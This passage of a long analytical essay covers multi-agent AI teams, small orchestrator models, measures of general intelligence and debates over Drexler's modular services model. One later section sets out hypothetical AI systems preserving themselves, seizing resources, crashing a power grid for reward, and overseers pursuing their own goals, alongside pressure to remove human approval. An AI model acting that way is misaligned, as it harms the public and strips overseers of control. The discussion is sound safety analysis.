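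Every kind of team did worse than a single agent at crafting. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory they could all see, and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs were unnecessary, and the messages used tokens the agents needed for reasoning.

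Decentralised teams did best in web research and office tasks, but beat the single agent by only three or four points. The differences in software repair and command-line work are less certain because Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks there for each combination, so each result could be off by about 20 points.

The agents in most of these teams ran the same model, so the gain in finance shows that dividing the work can help even without specialised models.

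### How equal the budgets were

Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens. A single agent took about 7 turns to finish a task and a centralised team about 28, so the team had about 170 tokens per turn, compared with the single agent's 670.

Token use may have been only loosely matched. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that Kim and colleagues matched averages and did not describe a token limit on each run. Centralised teams also had about a third as many successes per token as single agents, although their overall success rates were almost equal. This suggests that the teams used about three times as many tokens, perhaps because each agent had to read its own prompt. If so, the extra tokens may explain some of the teams' gains, which makes their losses more convincing.

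Larger teams need many more turns. A formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. With the same token budget, ten agents would have about 30 tokens per turn, which leaves little room for reasoning. Bigger budgets allow bigger teams. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents, although total token use kept rising with team size.

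### A threshold for adding agents

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts performance from the model, the task and the arrangement. In this equation, the effect of more agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect turns negative when P exceeds 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. The suggested reason is that a capable agent leaves less room for improvement, while the cost of coordination stays the same.

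The exact threshold is doubtful. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the 0.236 is no longer significant in a stricter analysis that accounts for having only six benchmarks. A team also doesn't always help when a single agent has a low success rate, as the web research and command-line results show. The equation was better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. It picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations left out of the fitting, while a random choice would be right 20% of the time.

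### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues used the traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. The figure was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams, relative to 1 for a single agent. They attribute the low figure for centralised teams to the orchestrator, which checks the agents' results before combining them.

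Teams typically failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent, so the earlier numbers do not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The independent teams were also a weak design, because their last component did not compare the answers. A majority vote would have removed some of the errors.

The effects of checking and extra communication depended on the type of mistake. Agents failed to use information established earlier in 16% to 25% of single-agent runs, but in 8% of runs with a central orchestrator. Hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication rules, misread messages or assigned conflicting work in 12% of runs, compared with 2% for centralised teams.

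### Why teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure in seven widely used multi-agent systems and counts them in 1,642 traces.

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | An agent repeats finished steps or does not recognise when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | An agent ignores another's input or does not ask for missing details |
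| Verification | 24% | A check is missing, incomplete or wrong |

The systems ran on models from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. But better models would not remove all of them, because some come from how people set up the system. Design changes brought gains of 9.4% in one case and 15.6% in another.

Liao and colleagues cite this study in reply to the objection that multi-agent systems often fail. They attribute these failures to fixed arrangements that people designed from their own assumptions about the task. The counts and the gains from redesign partly support this explanation, but it is hard to test if every team that fails is considered badly designed. In the crafting tests, a single agent also beat all four arrangements.

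### The reliability of long chains

Even a reliable agent often fails at a long task. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds with probability

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

Suppose a check after each step catches and repairs four errors in five. The chance that a step leaves an error falls from 5% to 1%, and the whole task succeeds with probability

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

This calculation assumes that every step must succeed, that failures are independent and that checks never damage correct work. In practice, an agent that misunderstands a request may get many steps wrong for the same reason. For a given average error rate, this concentrates the errors in fewer runs, so more than 36% of runs are flawless. But it can also make checks less useful, because a model that checks its own work may misunderstand the request in the same way. If checks caught and repaired only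 two in five errors, the success rate with independent steps would be 54%.

Liao and colleagues advise designers to put a critic or judge after a long chain of agents, and voting or verification before critical decisions. Their formula for the importance of a link between two agents multiplies the errors that can build up before the link by how strongly the link passes them on and by how much the final result depends on what follows. A check reduces how strongly the link passes errors on, so it is most useful where many errors can build up beforehand and the final result depends heavily on what follows.

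In the example, a single check after step 10 that repaired four in five of the runs that had failed by then would raise the success rate from 36% to 55%. The same check after step 20 would raise it to 87%, because it could repair errors from the whole chain. However, an error is usually harder to find among 20 steps than in one, and repairing it may mean repeating most of the work. If the final check repaired only two in five failed runs, the success rate would be 62%, well below the 82% from checking every step. A final check is also too late if an earlier step, such as a payment, cannot be undone, so there is good reason to verify before critical decisions.

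### Small models as orchestrators

An orchestrator may not need to be as capable as the agents it directs. In Kim and colleagues' web research tests, centralised teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers did better than those with a strong orchestrator and weak workers, for all three companies' models.

Su and colleagues at NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to train Orchestrator-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3-8B, to direct larger models and tools. The available tools included web search, a code interpreter, specialised mathematics and programming models, and general models such as GPT-5. Only right answers earned a reward, and its size depended on the answer's cost, the time it took and how well the choice of tools matched the user's stated preferences.

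The next table shows scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Costs are averages per question over the exam and FRAMES.

| Directing model | Available tools | Score (%) | Cost (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Basic tools | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Basic tools and other models | 30.6 | 27.6 |
| Orchestrator-8B | Basic tools and other models | 37.1 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools | 35.1 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools and other models | 21.2 | 17.8 |

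Most of the small model's improvement came from access to larger models, which raised its score by about 26 points before it was trained as an orchestrator. The training added another 6.5 points and cut the cost by two-thirds. GPT-5 did worse when it could call other models, because it gave much of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. Evidently, a strong model can still be bad at choosing helpers.

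Orchestrator-8B's main advantage over GPT-5 with basic tools is therefore cost. It scored two points higher for less than a third of the price. It also scored 80.2% on τ²-Bench, a test of tool use, compared with 77.7% for GPT-5. However, OpenAI had reported 84.2% for GPT-5 on that benchmark, which Su and colleagues could not reproduce.

Later projects also trained orchestrators to balance quality against cost. The orchestrator in *E³-Orch* (2026) chose between a cheap model and a stronger, more expensive one. During training, the cheap model's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on mathematics problems but fell from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld, a simulated household environment. The trained system needed about 27 steps per task, versus 36 for a version trained by a standard method.

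An orchestrator that spreads work across several models is not necessarily choosing well among them. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter orchestrator that learned to divide its calls almost equally among three models. An even split could mean that the models' skills complement one another, but assigning calls at random would produce the same split.

An orchestrator still needs some ability of its own to divide a task. *SciOrch* (2026) trained one to direct 16 commercial models on scientific questions. A 4-billion-parameter version could not divide the questions validly, so the paper used one with 8 billion. The smallest workable size probably depends on how hard the tasks are to divide.

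### Does a scaffold carry over to other tasks?

A scaffold adds generality only if it also helps with tasks its designers did not tune it for. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that gains on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Compared with one agent, the same centralised arrangement completed 81% more of the financial tasks but 50% fewer of the crafting tasks.

Orchestrator-8B is more encouraging. Su and colleagues say its training tasks, which included artificial ones from ten domains, differed markedly from the test benchmarks. The model therefore seems to have learned something about choosing tools that carries over to new questions.

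Su and colleagues also replaced the models the orchestrator could call with ones it had not seen in training, and gave it a written description of each. Its score fell from 37.1% to 22.0% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 80.2% to 48.8% on τ²-Bench, but only from 76.3% to 73.8% on FRAMES. The average cost per question nearly quadrupled, to 34.8 cents.

The new set did not include GPT-5, and other orchestrators scored lower too. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, fell from 34.6% to 17.8% on the exam. Orchestrator-8B still had the highest score on all three benchmarks. Its own drop therefore does not show that it had merely memorised which tools to use. Its skill at choosing tools carried over better than its overall performance, which depended heavily on the models it could call.

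The E³-Orch results suggest why training on one kind of task may not be enough. An orchestrator trained only on the mathematics problems might learn to favour the cheap model, which would be the wrong choice for the household tasks.

### When dividing the work helps

Dividing work among agents helps most when the subtasks are separable, communication takes little compute and the intermediate results can be checked. Financial analysis comes close to meeting all three conditions. One agent can read the filings without waiting for another to read the news, it can report its findings in a few lines, and the orchestrator can compare the figures with the source. Crafting fails the first condition because each step depends on the one before. Debate over a shared question often fails the second because the agents use compute to read messages that contain no new evidence.

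Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which agents built from many smaller theorems, met all three conditions unusually well. To use another agent's theorem, an agent needed only its statement, not its proof, which might be very long. Lean checked each proof, so a mistake in one could not spread unnoticed to the rest.

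## Would a large collection of specialists count as general intelligence?

If developers built a specialist for every kind of mental work that people routinely do, along with a router that always chose the right one, the collection would count as AGI, because AGI is defined by the tasks a system can perform. Some researchers would still deny that it was intelligent, because it could not carry an idea from one field to another. A fixed collection would also fail at tasks that nobody had foreseen, while one that could build new specialists might learn to do them. How quickly a collection learns is therefore a better sign of generality than how many specialists it has.

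### Calculators and experts

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, distinguish capability from intelligence. A calculator is capable because engineers gave it efficient methods for many arithmetic problems, but it cannot draw an analogy between two of those methods or adapt one to a new purpose. They define intelligence as solving a broad range of problems with a few compact ideas, which they call doing "more with less". Their example is the inverse square law. A physicist who understands that doubling the distance from a source cuts the strength of gravity to a quarter can apply the same rule to electric charge or sound. In their view, a gifted mathematician is good at analogies and often poor at calculation, and so is nothing like a vast collection of calculators.

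They concluded in 2025 that language models had at best shown capability. But they also gave mathematics as an example of intelligent work, so the proofs of autumn 2026 make the comparison with calculators harder to defend. Still, the models did not do more with less. OpenAI's agents produced far more text while solving the Navier–Stokes problem than anyone could write in a lifetime.

Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that most human thinking would fail this test of intelligence. His argument has three steps:

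1. Human experts rely on large stores of patterns from their own field, and their skill rarely carries over to other fields.
2. People regard this expertise as intelligence.
3. To be consistent, they should also regard an artificial system with the same structure as intelligent.

Kilov calls a large collection of specialists an "archipelago of experts". It might have millions of modules that share no principles, including one that diagnoses retinal diseases, one that plans supply chains and one that reads legal documents. He accepts that the inverse square law is a case of doing more with less, but thinks such cases are rare.

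### How often people notice an analogy

Kilov's main evidence against analogy as the basis of human thought comes from Gick and Holyoak's *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980). They asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would do nothing. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

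Some students had first read about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. Mines on every road would explode under a large force, so he divided his army into small groups that arrived by different roads at the same time. The table shows how many students found the matching solution to the medical problem.

| What the students had read | Hint that a story might help? | Found the solution, wholly or partly |
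|---|---|---|
| No story | No | 8% of 50 |
| The story, which they could reread | Yes | 76% of 47 |
| The story, memorised with two unrelated ones | No | 20% of 15 |
| The story, memorised with two unrelated ones | Yes | 92% of 12 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison, because only the hint differed. Two of the three students who succeeded without a hint said they had not thought of using the stories, so perhaps only one noticed the analogy. In another experiment, which had no unrelated stories to distract students, 41% of 17 students found the solution without a hint, and the total rose to 76% once they received one.

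The students' main difficulty was noticing that the story was relevant. Pedone et al. (2001) draw the same conclusion from this and later work. The hint did not explain the analogy, so the students still had to work out that the small groups of soldiers corresponded to weak rays. In an archipelago without shared representations, a medical module could not use such a hint, because it would have no information about the general.

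Even people who notice an analogy may fail to apply it. Kilov cites a later study in which students had to apply a method from one arithmetic problem to another. Only 50% to 68% succeeded, even when the researchers told them which numbers corresponded. He argues that people need knowledge of a field both to recognise an analogy and to apply it.

### Surgeons, chess players and scientists

Kilov also cites a study of surgeons who used a virtual-reality simulator of keyhole surgery. Only earlier experience with the simulator predicted their scores, while years of practice and the number of operations they had performed did not. This could mean that surgical skill is very narrow, or that the simulator was a poor imitation of surgery. Another study he cites supports the second explanation, since it found that simulator scores were poor predictors of performance with patients.

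Radiologists, who search medical images for signs of disease, were only as good as other people at finding the hidden character in *Where's Waldo?* pictures. Their special skill did not transfer, but they could still do the puzzle, which a program that could only read X-rays could not attempt. Kilov's comparison leaves out the broad set of ordinary abilities that human experts have in addition to their speciality.

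In chess, experts remember positions from real games much better than beginners do, but most of this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed randomly. Kilov takes this as evidence that experts rely on familiar patterns. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined studies from several fields and found that experts keep some advantage with random material. The correlation between expertise and recall was moderate.

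*Expertise and processing distorted structure in chess* offers two explanations for the remaining advantage. Experts may know so many patterns that some turn up by chance on a random board, which would fit Kilov's view. Or they may have special strategies for unfamiliar positions, which would be a more flexible skill. However, these experiments tested memory, and an expert who cannot remember a random position might still play well from it.

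Kilov's strongest evidence is that experts can struggle more than less skilled people when the rules change. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, better players found it harder to adapt. Expert accountants likewise had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law that replaced an old one. Expertise can evidently get in the way of learning. But these people were relearning something they already did by habit, so we can infer little from the results about how well they would learn an unrelated subject.

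Even scientific creativity may depend less on unifying ideas than it seems. Kilov suggests that scientists try many ideas without knowing which will work and keep the few that do, so some will succeed repeatedly by luck. He compares them to 10,000 people each tossing a coin 20 times, and says that about ten would get 15 or more heads. The correct number is about 207, which strengthens his point. Luck could explain why one scientist has more successes than another, but not how people come up with ideas worth testing or recognise a good one.

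### Transfer and the ability to learn

Most of Kilov's evidence is about transfer, or how well training in one field prepares a person for another. General intelligence also depends on acquisition, or how well a person can learn the second field when taught it. A surgeon who cannot do an accountant's job today could train as an accountant, so failures of transfer do not show that people lack a general ability to acquire specialities.

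Krakauer and colleagues include learning in their account of intelligence. They describe research in which monkeys and people learned associations between symbols that depended on a hidden context. Both could learn by trial and error, and they developed similar patterns of brain activity. But people could also learn from a spoken explanation, which produced the same pattern within minutes.

Kilov could reply that surgeons and accountants train for years, largely by collecting more patterns. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and denies that human cognition is general in any meaningful way. But it points out that a definition based on learning has a natural measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks. A fixed archipelago would score zero, however many modules it had.

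Drexler's collection of services would score above zero on Chollet's definition of intelligence, because some of its services develop new ones. This is the best reply to the objection that a collection of specialists cannot learn. How high it scores depends on how much data it needs to develop each new specialist. If a person can learn a task from 20 examples and the collection needs 5,000, both can eventually do it, but the person is far more intelligent by this definition.

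It also matters whether new specialists take less data and computing to build as the collection grows. If the thousandth takes as much as the first, the collection is only getting bigger. If it takes much less, because the development services reuse what earlier specialists learned, the collection is also becoming more efficient. But its specialists would then share knowledge, and Kilov's picture of them as isolated islands would no longer fit.

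Sharing between specialists is more valuable when tasks cross fields. Developers could not build a separate module for every combination of specialities, so something in the system would have to combine skills in ways nobody had planned.

### Does narrow progress add up?

An older objection is that success on narrow tasks may not bring researchers any closer to general ability. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the assumption that it does the "first-step fallacy". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Melanie Mitchell, one of Krakauer's co-authors, took up the objection in her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*. She argued that several fallacies make AI researchers overconfident, including the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum.

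The objection is sound as a warning. Nobody could extend Deep Blue into a system that translated letters, for example. But work on narrow problems can contribute training methods and data, as it did in mathematics and programming. The objection is therefore stronger against combining finished specialists than against research on narrow problems.

### Measuring uneven ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It proposes a test that covers a person's whole range of mental abilities, based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard psychological account of those abilities. The test gives equal weight to ten areas: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

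GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, though both are now well behind the best models. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even a system with a total of 90% would be severely limited if it could not store memories, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds the penalty for such gaps into the total. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, he uses the generalised mean

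M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The lower p is, the less a high score can make up for a low one. At p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. Fourati's final measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

| Mean | A system scoring 90, 90 and 10 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
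| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 63 | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 43 | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Average from p = −1 to 1 | 43 | 7 | 24 |

In the made-up system, raising the weakest score from 10 to 30 would lift the geometric mean from 43 to 62, while raising one of the strong scores from 90 to 100 would lift it only to 45. Developers who wanted a better result would therefore have to work on the weakest area.

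The figures for GPT-5 are less solid than they look. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so GPT-5's should be zero. It is 16 only because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formula usable. If he had chosen a number a hundred times smaller, the result would have been about 10. The final score of 24 also depends partly on this choice. (His arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total that Hendrycks and colleagues report.)

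The choice of areas matters too, because an ordinary average within an area can hide a gap. GPT-5 scored 70% for reasoning, although it scored zero on the part that tests working out unstated rules from feedback. With a weighted geometric mean of the parts, its reasoning score falls to 19%.

Neither measure depends on how developers built the system. Ten specialists that each scored 90 in a different area would together score 90 on every kind of mean. A fixed collection of specialists would still do badly at storing memories, since that part of the test requires retaining new information. The test covers the abilities of one educated adult, and Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly exclude the combined expertise of all educated people. A collection could therefore do many professional jobs and still fall short of AGI on their definition.

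### A common factor in benchmark scores

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman explained this pattern in 1904 with a single factor, g, for general intelligence. In human tests, the strongest common factor usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked for a similar factor in AI models. David Krakauer is also first author on the paper on calculators.

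He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, though only 42% of the possible scores were available. His main analysis covered the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models.

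This factor accounted for 90% of the variation, partly because later models were better at everything. When Krakauer removed that trend, the figure fell to 77%. He also compared models from the same period, and the factor accounted for 92% of the variation among those released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released between April and September 2024.

Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation. Developers had begun to use different designs and training methods, and models could use tools such as code interpreters for procedural work. He suggests that AI is coming to resemble Minsky's society of mind.

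The data give this explanation only weak support. Each period includes just seven models, and Krakauer did not test whether tools caused the change. The benchmarks in his set were designed for models without tools. Another possible cause is that the best models were approaching full marks on some benchmarks, which leaves less variation to compare. For models released after September 2024, he reports 64% on a set of four benchmarks, but that figure is based on only four models.

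Krakauer also reports that the factor itself changed direction, giving more weight to some benchmarks and less to others. The largest change, 6.4 degrees, came when he added a single model, DeepSeek-V3. Two directions 6.4 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so even then the factor hardly changed.

The common factor was still strong after it fell. If the five benchmarks had nothing in common, the largest factor would account for about 20% of the variation in a large sample. Small samples give higher figures by chance, but when Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models, the figure stayed below about 58% in 95% of trials. His tests also found no reliable second factor. Up to 2025, a model that was better at one kind of task was usually better at the others. We wouldn't expect this if each developer were adding unrelated specialists. But a common factor doesn't show that a model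 has a single general ability, because similar training data could also make the scores rise together.

### Do tools count as part of the system?

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for outside aids that hide a model's weakness. For example, developers give a model a search engine because its recall is unreliable, or a very long input because it cannot store new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that these aids create a "brittle illusion of general capability", and that long inputs will not work for tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated information.

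Other outside aids have since supported work on that scale, such as the searchable record of smaller theorems used in the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But each entry in that record was a precise statement that Lean could check. Remembering how a client likes to work, or why a project changed direction last month, may be much harder.

Krakauer takes the opposite view and compares testing a model without tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence without letting them write. In his view, much of what makes human thought distinctive, including mathematics and science, developed through tools such as writing, long after the brain had stopped changing much. Intelligence would then belong to a person or model together with the tools they use.

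Tools can hide differences in ability, though. Kilov describes a 1998 chess event in which Kasparov and his opponent could both use a computer. Kasparov had beaten the same opponent 4–0 a month earlier, but this time they drew 3–3. Once computers handled the tactical calculations, his advantage in that skill no longer helped him.

When judging a collection of specialists, it makes little sense to exclude a component just because it is separate from the others. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for separate components too, since they suggest that long-term memory could be a module that keeps adjusting a model's parameters. Their better objection to search is that it finds facts in a database but does not retain what the system learned from experience. A memory module that reliably retained this learning would fill the gap.

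Whether to test with tools depends on what the tester wants to know. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system should test it with the tools its doctors will have. It should also test the system without those tools, to find out what it would do if the connection to the patient database failed.

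## Would a modular system stay modular?

Even if developers first reach general AI by combining specialised systems, they may not keep the parts separate. They could merge services that need the same skills, let a tool act instead of only giving advice, or replace the whole collection with one model. Each change can improve performance but removes a boundary that Drexler relied on for control. Developers have largely stopped training a separate model for each language task, but they still build their products from separate parts.

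### Ngo's dilemma

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo discussed the services model with Drexler several times before writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). His main objection is that more powerful individual services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

A service that could run a whole lawsuit, for example, would have to plan, investigate and persuade, so making it safe might be almost as hard as making a general agent safe. Services that only find cases, check citations or draft paragraphs would be much easier to test, but something else would have to work out the argument. Some tasks may still suit services of intermediate size. The teams that did well at financial analysis, for instance, divided the work into fairly simple jobs.

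Ngo thinks many complex tasks do not divide so easily. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression changed as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the comments. The first would have to send the second a summary, and the comments might depend on a detail the summary left out.

He accepts modules as such, since the human brain has specialised regions too, but he objects to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each module does. End-to-end training can find divisions of labour that no engineer would think of, and he expects systems trained this way to outperform systems that people divide up by hand.

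Drexler replies that end-to-end training suits a single task with a single measure of success, while general ability covers many tasks. He asks what inputs and score could efficiently train one system in both witty conversation and skilful driving. He also argues that separately trained parts can be more reliable. A system that learns only from roads will rarely see a child chase a ball, but a model of human behaviour could learn this behaviour from playgrounds and then help with driving.

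Language models have weakened this reply. Training a model on the single objective of predicting the next word teaches it a good deal about translation, law and programming at once. However, Drexler's example of driving has held up well. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* points out that language models still cannot drive a car. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, but they use a different model, which could not write an article.

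### Shared skills and the overseer

People use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. Ngo argues that if many services also need similar faculties, merging the services would probably be more efficient. A merged system that could learn new tasks as quickly as people do would be better still, because nobody would have to keep retraining it. But that system would be the kind of AGI that Drexler hoped to make unnecessary.

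Drexler could instead make each shared faculty a service that the others call. This works well for arithmetic, where a short request gets a complete answer. It is harder for a faculty such as judging relevance, because the request would have to include almost everything about the task.

The system also needs an overseer to combine the services when a new task arrives. Ngo thinks this overseer would need to understand the world broadly and follow complex plans over long periods. If it had its own goals, it could use the other services to pursue them. He expects Drexler to answer that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services. In that case, they disagree about how well a divided overseer would perform.

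Orchestrator-8B, the small model that directed larger ones on exam questions, shows that an overseer can be less capable than the systems it directs. But each question was a short task with one correct answer. A year-long project with changing aims and no single correct answer would be a much better test of Ngo's claim.

### Shah's prediction

Rohin Shah expects services to come first and integrated systems to overtake them. He expects the change to be gradual, with integrated systems taking over a particular task once developers have enough data, computing power and model capacity. His main evidence is that end-to-end networks greatly improved performance in computer vision, language processing and robotics, where engineers had built systems from separate stages. He accepts that a structured system would cope better with situations unlike those it was trained on.

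Shah suspects that people divide large tasks mainly because their brains are limited, so a large enough network would have less need to do so. Drexler thinks the divisions lie in the tasks themselves, because most fields have little to do with one another. Researchers could test this by training one network on two unrelated tasks, with optional connections between its halves, and measuring how much it uses them after training.

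Integration can also happen without anyone merging the services. Suppose a translator, a keyboard's auto-correction and an email sorter all use the same language service. If developers train the four together, the training will also adjust the language service in response to errors in the translations and corrections. The four would still look separate on a diagram, but they might exchange long lists of numbers that only the networks trained on them can interpret. Drexler accepts that components can be distinct yet deeply integrated. Shah objects that engineers would find it much harder to tell what information a service had.

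Developers are also training models to suit particular scaffolds. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said in Semafor's *Microsoft’s AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played* that a model must be "tuned to the harness", another word for the scaffold. Microsoft collects records of how people and models use its programming tools, and it wants its models to be the best in the world at using those tools. A model trained this way may work less well in another company's scaffold, so the model and scaffold are harder to replace separately.

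Shah's prediction fits olympiad mathematics and programming contests well, since general models overtook the specialised systems there, but it does not yet fit hurricane forecasting. Even in mathematics, the general models kept using a separate proof checker, so integration inside the model did not make the whole system a single network.

### Why tools might become agents

A navigation app suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person, while a driverless car chooses the route and drives it. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, calls the first kind of system a tool and the second an agent. He expects agents to outcompete tools because users want to reach their destination rather than just get good directions, and because a system that can act will also become better at reasoning.

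To see why acting helps, suppose a laboratory wants to know the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 °C, above which a new alloy fails. It can afford ten tests. If engineers space the tests evenly and ask an AI system to analyse the results, the answer will be a range about 91 degrees wide. If the system chooses each temperature after seeing the previous result, it can halve the range every time. After ten tests, the range is

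1,000 / 2^10 ≈ 1 degree

The same principle applies inside a computer. A system can choose which examples to learn from, how long to think, and when to search a database or run a program. Gwern listed such choices as sources of intelligence, and today's agents make many of them. For example, when o3 wrote a slow, simple program to check its faster one, it was gathering information that its first answer did not contain.

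Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent does at least as well as the best tool. An agent can always imitate a tool by only reporting its answer, and the best agent will do better whenever acting helps. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act. The proof concerns only performance. If a tool gives a wrong answer, people have a chance to notice the mistake, but an agent may already have acted on it.

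### Can an agent have a bounded task?

Drexler accepts that some services will be agents, but denies that they need open-ended goals. The system in the alloy example chooses ten temperatures, reports the result and stops. It would gain nothing from preventing its own shutdown or taking over another laboratory.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a wide range of goals would give an AI system reasons to preserve itself, acquire resources and become more intelligent, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Drexler replies that it applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. On a bounded task, training for efficiency would tend to remove such efforts as waste.

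A task can have a narrow subject and still be unbounded, though. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky remarking that a machine told to play the best possible game of chess could have a reason to turn every available resource into chess-playing machinery. A bounded task also needs limits on time and resources, such as finding the best move the program can in one minute on one computer.

Developers can leave those limits out. Drexler describes a system that learns by trial and error, has full access to the internet, and earns a reward when money flows into certain accounts. It could bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid to make them fall. He concludes that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe general agents, and that somebody will probably build such agents unless others prevent it.

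Gwern's argument therefore explains why developers give their systems more freedom to act, and Drexler's explains why that freedom need not come with open-ended goals. But someone who wants a system to make as much money as possible has no obvious point at which to stop it, and neither argument removes the incentive to keep it running.

### The pressure to remove people

Ngo expects companies to take people out of decisions to become more efficient. He imagines a company where one AI system sets strategy, another carries it out, and the chief executive cannot improve on either. The company would have no reason to keep the executive, and its separate systems might merge into one that both decided and acted, perhaps to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

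Gwern makes a similar argument about speed. If human approval takes half the time of each trade, speeding up the rest of a trading system can at most double its speed. People can also make the results worse. When people and computers first played chess as teams, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Human players now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

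Drexler concedes that machines will take over decisions where speed is critical, such as launching defensive missiles. He expects leaders to keep strategic choices, which rarely need that speed, and people can approve in advance a plan that allows fast responses later. If an executive takes a week to approve a two-year project, removing the approval would save less than 1% of the time. A company or government also has to decide what it wants, whereas in chess the rules define winning.

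But people can keep their authority and stop using their judgement. Gwern mentions drivers who follow a navigation app without thinking, and signs that the operators of American military drones were becoming rubber stamps. An executive might likewise approve every recommendation without reading it. Drexler's argument is a good reason to expect leaders to keep the power to refuse, but it doesn't show that they would still know when to use it.

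### How foundation models changed the costs

Drexler published his report in early 2019, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-2, one of the first widely known foundation models. In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that foundation models had changed the economics of AI services. He had taken the services model to suggest that developers would train a new system for each task, which is wasteful if each system has to learn much of the same material.

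In Barnett's example, training a separate model to automate one task costs $1 trillion, so ten tasks cost $10 trillion. Alternatively, a company could spend $999 billion on a general model and another $1 billion on adapting it to each task. In billions of dollars, ten tasks would then cost

999 + 10 × 1 = 1,009

or $1.009 trillion, about a tenth as much. The first task costs $1 trillion either way. Each further task costs a thousandth of what a separate model would.

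The timing of automation would also differ. Companies using separate models would automate gradually, starting with the most profitable tasks. With a general model, they could automate almost nothing until it was ready, and then a great deal very quickly. Barnett notes that the change may be less abrupt, because each generation of models is somewhat more general than the one before.

The example assumes that a model for one task costs as much as the general model and its first adaptation together. More generally, let G be the cost of the general model, a the cost of adapting it to one task, and s the cost of training a separate model for one task. If s is greater than a, the general model is cheaper overall when the number of tasks exceeds

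G / (s − a)

In Barnett's example, this figure is 1. If a separate model cost only $10 billion, it would be 111. His argument is therefore most convincing for jobs such as legal research and customer service, which rely on much of the same knowledge of language and the world. It is less convincing for hurricane forecasting, which a specialised model can do without learning to write.

### Why specialised versions would still exist

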